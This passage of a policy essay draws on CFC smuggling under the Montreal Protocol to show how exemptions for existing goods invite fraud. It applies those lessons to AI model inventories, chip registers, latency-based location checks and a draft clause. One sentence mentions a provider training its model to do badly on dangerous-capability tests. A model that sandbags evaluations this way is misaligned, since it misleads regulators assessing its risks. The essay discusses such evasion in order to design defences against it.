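The stricter petition was cheap to complete. EPA expected about 140 petitions a year and estimated that the extra questions would add half an hour to each, or $113 to $187 a year for a typical small importer. The estimate leaves out the cost to a recycler whose gas is genuine but who has no records of where it came from.

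In 2020 EPA judged that the process had generally given it enough information to verify that gas was previously used, which is weaker evidence of success than a fall in successful false claims. The agency also relaxed the rule for halon banks, which store fire-fighting gas from many sources and often lack records of its origin. An official letter from the foreign government can now replace some of the source information. EPA had proposed this for CFCs too, but limited it to halons after commenters warned of misuse and scientists found unexpected CFC-11 emissions. The change helps airlines, which still need halon, but a careless or corrupt official could certify new gas as used.

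### Licences under the Montreal Amendment

One country's petitions cannot stop a trader from shipping the same gas elsewhere. In 1997 the Montreal Protocol's members agreed that every country should license imports and exports of controlled substances, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. The Montreal Amendment gave each country until 1 January 2000, or until three months after the amendment took effect there, whichever was later. An export licence helps expose laundering because the exporting government should know whether its country has enough recycling plants to supply the shipment.

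The amendment changed little in the United States at first. EPA decided that its existing allowances and petition approvals counted as licences. For HCFCs, it temporarily treated any company that filed quarterly reports as a licence holder.

Other countries were slow to join or to enforce their own limits. Clark and Newman report that only 63 countries had ratified the amendment by October 2001. Nepal capped that year's imports of ozone-depleting substances at 26 tonnes, but traders there held bank letters of credit for 368 tonnes.

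In 2006 Brack and colleagues found that hardly anyone had assessed whether the licensing systems worked. Many countries still did not license exports. When officials compared countries' import and export records in 2004, the totals for CFCs differed by almost 13% on average. Some of the difference could have come from honest mistakes, since governments often confused goods passing through a port with goods they had imported and re-exported. But a discrepancy that large could also hide a good deal of laundered CFCs.

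Grabiel and Comerford (2013) report in *Enforcement Strategies for Combating the Illegal Trade in HCFCs and Methyl Bromide* that licensing has since spread to nearly every country and that illegal trade in CFCs declined significantly. They credit the decline to governments, industry, researchers and campaign groups together.

### Did the rules reduce illegal imports?

The best American figures come from consultants to EPA. They estimated that illegal imports of CFC-12 fell from 15–30 million pounds in 1994–95 to 5–10 million in 1996–97, according to the Department of Justice's *Texas Man Arrested for Smuggling Freon into U.S* (1999). The fall could be anywhere from a third (15 million to 10 million) to five-sixths (30 million to 5 million). *How much CFC-12 is actually left?* (Mahoney, 1999) reports from a study for EPA that the volume halved. Mahoney adds that the study's high estimates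 of the CFC-12 market were more than double its low ones.

The decline is probably real, but several possible causes began at about the same time. The petition process began in May 1995, and the government's joint task force against smuggling started the same year. Ordinary production for the American market ended on 1 January 1996. By June 1999 the task force had secured 88 convictions, with sentences totalling 48 years in prison and $68 million in fines and restitution. The Department of Justice attributes the decline to law enforcement, while Clark and Newman credit both the task force and tighter import procedures. The stricter petition rules cannot have contributed, because they took effect five years after the period the estimate covers.

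The estimates also cover every kind of illegal import. Most American smugglers in that period declared their gas as transit cargo, so even a perfect petition process would have stopped only some of them.

Demand for CFC-12 was also falling. Mahoney reports American demand of 27 million pounds a year, 83% of it for vehicle air conditioning. As owners scrapped or converted old cars, fewer people needed the gas, and smuggling would have become less profitable even without new rules. Isolating the effect of petitions would require yearly figures for each method of fraud, and none exist. If such figures showed that false recycling claims fell faster than false transit claims after May 1995, the petitions would be the likely cause.

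Some offenders changed their methods or routes. Minnesota Daily's *Government cracks down CFC smuggling* quotes the head of the US Customs Service on a shift from Florida to the Southwest, where the gas came in through Mexico. In the Texas case, prosecutors said two men had built refrigeration units that could hold more than 2,500 pounds of CFC-12 but needed only three or four pounds to run. The men allegedly had the units filled in Venezuela and emptied them in the United States. One of the two pleaded guilty to smuggling 75,000 pounds. A petition process for used gas could not catch this, because the men never declared the gas.

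Smuggling also grew in developing countries after their own limits began in 1999. About 880 tonnes entered India illegally between early 1999 and March 2000, or roughly 12% of national consumption.

The EU instead banned the sale and use of CFCs, except for a few essential uses. Clark and Newman write that this made illegal trade easier to spot. A dealer offering CFC-12 could no longer justify it as old stock, so inspectors did not need to establish its age. Danish companies still found cylinders of smuggled CFC-12 labelled as HCFC-22.

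### Design choices and the fraud they leave possible

Lawmakers who want to keep an exemption can narrow it in several ways.

| Design | Main cost | Fraud that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A closed inventory that owners declare by the cut-off date | Owners must count their stock, and those who miss the deadline lose the exemption | Declaring goods that do not exist, then making them later |
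| Exempting individual items instead of a type | Makers cannot go on selling an old design, and each unit needs a record | Copying a serial number onto a new unit |
| Requiring the claimant to prove age | Honest owners without records lose out | Forged papers, or a brief use arranged to create a history |
| Limits on transfer or use | Owners cannot sell to the people who need the goods most | False buyers, and diversion after the sale |
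| A cap on volume | Too low a cap causes shortages, and any cap favours the companies that get a share | New goods sold within the cap, or exaggerated past sales to get a larger share |
| A sunset date | Owners may have to scrap things that still work | Laundering until that date, and false claims for any extension |
| Counting exempt goods within the quota | Recycling becomes less attractive, because used goods take up quota | Ordinary smuggling outside the quota |

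Counting exempt goods within the quota is the only one of these designs that removes the reason to lie about the goods' age. Suppose a company may import 100 tonnes of refrigerant a year, and used gas does not count toward that limit. The company can import 100 tonnes of new gas and another 100 tonnes of new gas falsely labelled as used. It would gain nothing from the false label if used gas counted toward the limit.

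Two commenters proposed this to EPA in 1995. The agency refused, partly because it thought little reclaimed gas was entering the country and that it could check the foreign reclamation plants. The proposal would also have become an import ban within months, because the quota was about to fall to zero, so this design suits a gradual reduction better than a complete ban.

The other designs work best in combination. A cap limits the damage from a false claim but doesn't expose it. An inventory helps inspectors identify the item, but only if someone checks the original count. The American limit on glider trucks combined a cap with past production figures that companies could no longer change. A similar rule for refrigerants would have given each dealer an allowance based on the stock inspectors counted at the cut-off date.

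Penalties can support any of these designs. In January 2021 EPA listed a maximum fine of $48,192 for each kilogram of new HCFC imported without an allowance. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that fine would cost a smuggler an average of $48 a kilogram, more than the $35 that "recycled" CFC-12 once sold for in Europe. But courts may impose much less than the maximum, and a small company may be unable to pay.

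### Narrowing exemptions for AI models

A regulator could create a closed inventory of AI models by asking providers to submit a hash of each model's weights by the cut-off date. Providers would also need to submit evidence that each model was already on the market. Otherwise, they could register experimental models and release one later under the exemption.

For a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, the record should cover the whole design, including the code, settings and intended purpose. Many suppliers build on another company's model and never see its weights, so the model's provider would have to file the hash of the weights and give the supplier a reference number for that version.

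The EU could still do this for high-risk systems, because the first cut-off date is 2 December 2027. Its law does not require exempt systems to register, but national authorities could invite suppliers to file records voluntarily. A supplier that expects to rely on the exemption in 2032 would have good reason to accept, because old invoices and its own code history may not persuade a court. For general-purpose models, the cut-off date passed in August 2025. Copies that outsiders downloaded before then can serve as evidence for published models, but a provider of a closed model would have to rely on older records.

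An inventory also needs a definition of change that applies to the original provider. The EU could extend its one-third test, which now covers only others who modify the model. The test should add up all training since the cut-off date, or a company could avoid it by splitting a large upgrade into small ones.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this work by tying duties to the developer, as California and New York do for safety frameworks and incident reports. A developer might then try to stay under the revenue threshold, for example by moving a model to a smaller company, so the law has to count the revenue of related companies together.

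Duties can also depend on what a model can do now. If a regulator requires safeguards for any model that can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, its release date doesn't matter. But a poor test may miss an ability, and a provider may train its model to do badly on the test. Testing also costs more than checking a release date.

Whether to exempt an old model should depend on the duty. Incident reports and tests for dangerous abilities concern a model's present risks, and an old model can cause as much harm as a new one, so there is little reason to exempt it from either. An exemption makes more sense for a duty to describe training data, because the provider may have discarded the records before any law required them.

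### Registers and location checks for chips

A chip register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. For the older Nvidia chips in China, the useful list dates from when the restrictions began. Nvidia and its distributors should have records of the H800s they shipped before October 2023. An investigator who found an H800 in a Chinese data centre could check its serial number against those records. A missing number would suggest that the chip arrived after the restrictions began, although it could also have arrived earlier through an unrecorded resale.

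American officials cannot make Chinese owners register their chips. They have more influence over exporters and over data centres in countries that want to keep buying. The January 2026 policy on the H200 already caps shipments and requires laboratory tests of samples, but neither measure shows whether a chip moves after delivery.

A location check could help with later movement. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so the time between sending and receiving sets a maximum distance:

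distance ≤ speed of light × time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. A slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved, because the network might be congested.

This would have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, if the allegations are true, since a serial-number label cannot sign a message. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use it to answer from a cheap device in Singapore while the chip ran in China. Chips without a protected key could not be checked this way. A law that exempted those older chips would give smugglers a reason to present newer ones as old.

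Location checks also do not show when a chip arrived. An A100 in Shanghai may have been imported legally in 2021 or illegally in 2024, and its reply would take the same time in either case.

### Existing models and chips in an international agreement

An international agreement to limit AI training or computing power would need a rule for what countries already have. The Montreal Protocol excluded used gas from each country's limit, which made it possible to pass off new gas as recycled. An agreement that excluded existing chips would create the same problem. A country with a limit of one million chips could own two million and falsely claim that half predated the agreement.

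Counting existing chips within the limit would make their age irrelevant, but it would give governments and companies a reason to hide them. Chip owners would understate their stock if each declared chip used up part of their quota or brought inspections, whereas refrigerant dealers would overstate theirs because they may sell each cylinder they declare. Inspectors would need to compare declarations with manufacturers' sales, and the agreement could treat any undeclared chip as illegal, whatever its age.

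Models raise the opposite problem if the agreement bans large new training runs but lets countries keep existing models. A developer could secretly train a model and claim to have finished before the ban. To prevent this, the agreement could require every developer to lodge hashes of all its models, including unreleased ones, by the starting date. An international body could hold the hashes without seeing the weights. A developer might still lodge the hash of an unfinished model and continue training it, so the agreement would also need to limit later changes.

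The ozone treaty's members took ten years to agree on licensing, and by then smuggling was well established. Brack and colleagues compared the treaty with nine other international systems, most of which used a single licensing system for all members. Several also required the importing country to consent before a shipment left, which seemed to work well. Chip exporters could use the same procedure. Requiring consent would do little to control model weights, which a company can send abroad over the internet without passing through customs.

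### A draft clause and three cases

The following clause for general-purpose models combines several of these designs. The dates and limits are only illustrative.

1. A provider that released a model before 1 January 2028 has until 1 January 2030 to meet the documentation duties for that model.
2. By 1 January 2028 the provider must lodge a hash of the weights, evidence of the release and a record of the computing power used in training. It must also keep a copy of the weights.
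3. The extra time covers later versions that anyone builds from those weights. It ends for a version if all further training exceeds one-third of the original computing power, or if the version reaches a published level of dangerous capability.
4. A provider may release a security or safety fix immediately, but must lodge the new hash and its test results within 30 days.
5. Anyone who relies on the extra time must prove that the version qualifies.
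6. The duties to report serious incidents and to test for dangerous capabilities apply to every model from the start.

If a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and releases it in 2027, further training may use up to 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

In March 2028 the company learns that a certain phrase makes the model reveal private data. It fixes this with a security patch that takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations of extra training, or 0.01% of the original training compute. The patched version has a different hash, but the company can release it the same day and lodge the new hash later. The model keeps its extra time. If the regulator suspects the company has hidden an upgrade in the patch, it can compare the new weights with the stored copy and test both versions.

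**A large post-training upgrade.** The company next plans to use 3 × 10²⁴ operations to improve the model's programming. This is half the original computing power, so the upgraded version must meet the documentation duties at once. The company can still sell the old version under the exemption. Splitting the work into five equal upgrades would not avoid the duties, because the running total would pass the limit with the fourth (2.4 × 10²⁴).

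The company might instead train the model on a stronger model's answers, using only 10²³ operations, well within the limit on computing power. The capability test would end the extra time if the model became dangerous enough, but a smaller improvement would remain exempt. Lawmakers could lower the capability threshold, but the test would then catch more ordinary updates.

**A new model under an old name.** Finally, the company trains a model from new random weights, using 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and sells it under the 2027 name. The hash does not match, and a comparison with the stored weights should find no link. The company cannot prove that it built the model from the old one, so it gets no extra time.

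A more careful cheat would start from the old weights, use the same 2 × 10²⁵ operations and report only a tenth of them. The comparison would then find a genuine link to the old model, and the regulator would have to uncover the false figure through chip records, electricity bills or a former employee. The company could also show inspectors the old model while its customers used the new one. Current tests of online services are least reliable when the substitute is a close successor, so inspectors would need access to the company's servers.

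### Objections

Companies may object that the clause is retroactive, because it imposes duties on models they have already trained. It does not punish them for the training, and it gives them two years to comply, but it may require records that no longer exist. The EU reasonably lets providers leave gaps if they explain why they cannot fill them. This excuse would be much weaker for models released after the cut-off date.

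The burden on small firms depends on which paragraph applies to them. Lodging a hash costs almost nothing, but capability testing could be expensive. A €50,000 bill would be 5% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of €1 million, and 0.05% for one with €100 million. The regulator could provide free standard tests, and a small company that uses an unmodified model could rely on the original provider's results. Exempting small firms completely would be riskier, because a large developer could release its models through a small firm.

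The objection about safety fixes is most serious for high-risk systems, whose exemption in the EU has no end date. The draft clause reduces the problem by allowing fixes before review. EPA's 40-working-day review was tolerable for refrigerant, partly because importers often waited six months after approval to ship it, but eight weeks is too long to leave a model leaking private data. Some suppliers would still describe improvements as fixes, so the regulator would have to test a sample of the claimed fixes. A sunset date also helps, because a supplier that must comply in two years anyway gains little from leaving a fault in place.

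Published weights are harder to regulate because nobody can recall them. If a developer publishes a model in 2027, people will still have identical copies in 2035, whatever the sunset date. A law can still require the developer to publish missing documentation and impose duties on companies that offer the model as a service. A company that runs an unmodified copy could use the lodged hash to prove that the copy is unmodified. But regulators may never find out about someone who modifies the model on a private computer. Lawmakers therefore have to act before a dangerous model is published, because tightening the exemption afterwards will affect only the users inspectors can find.
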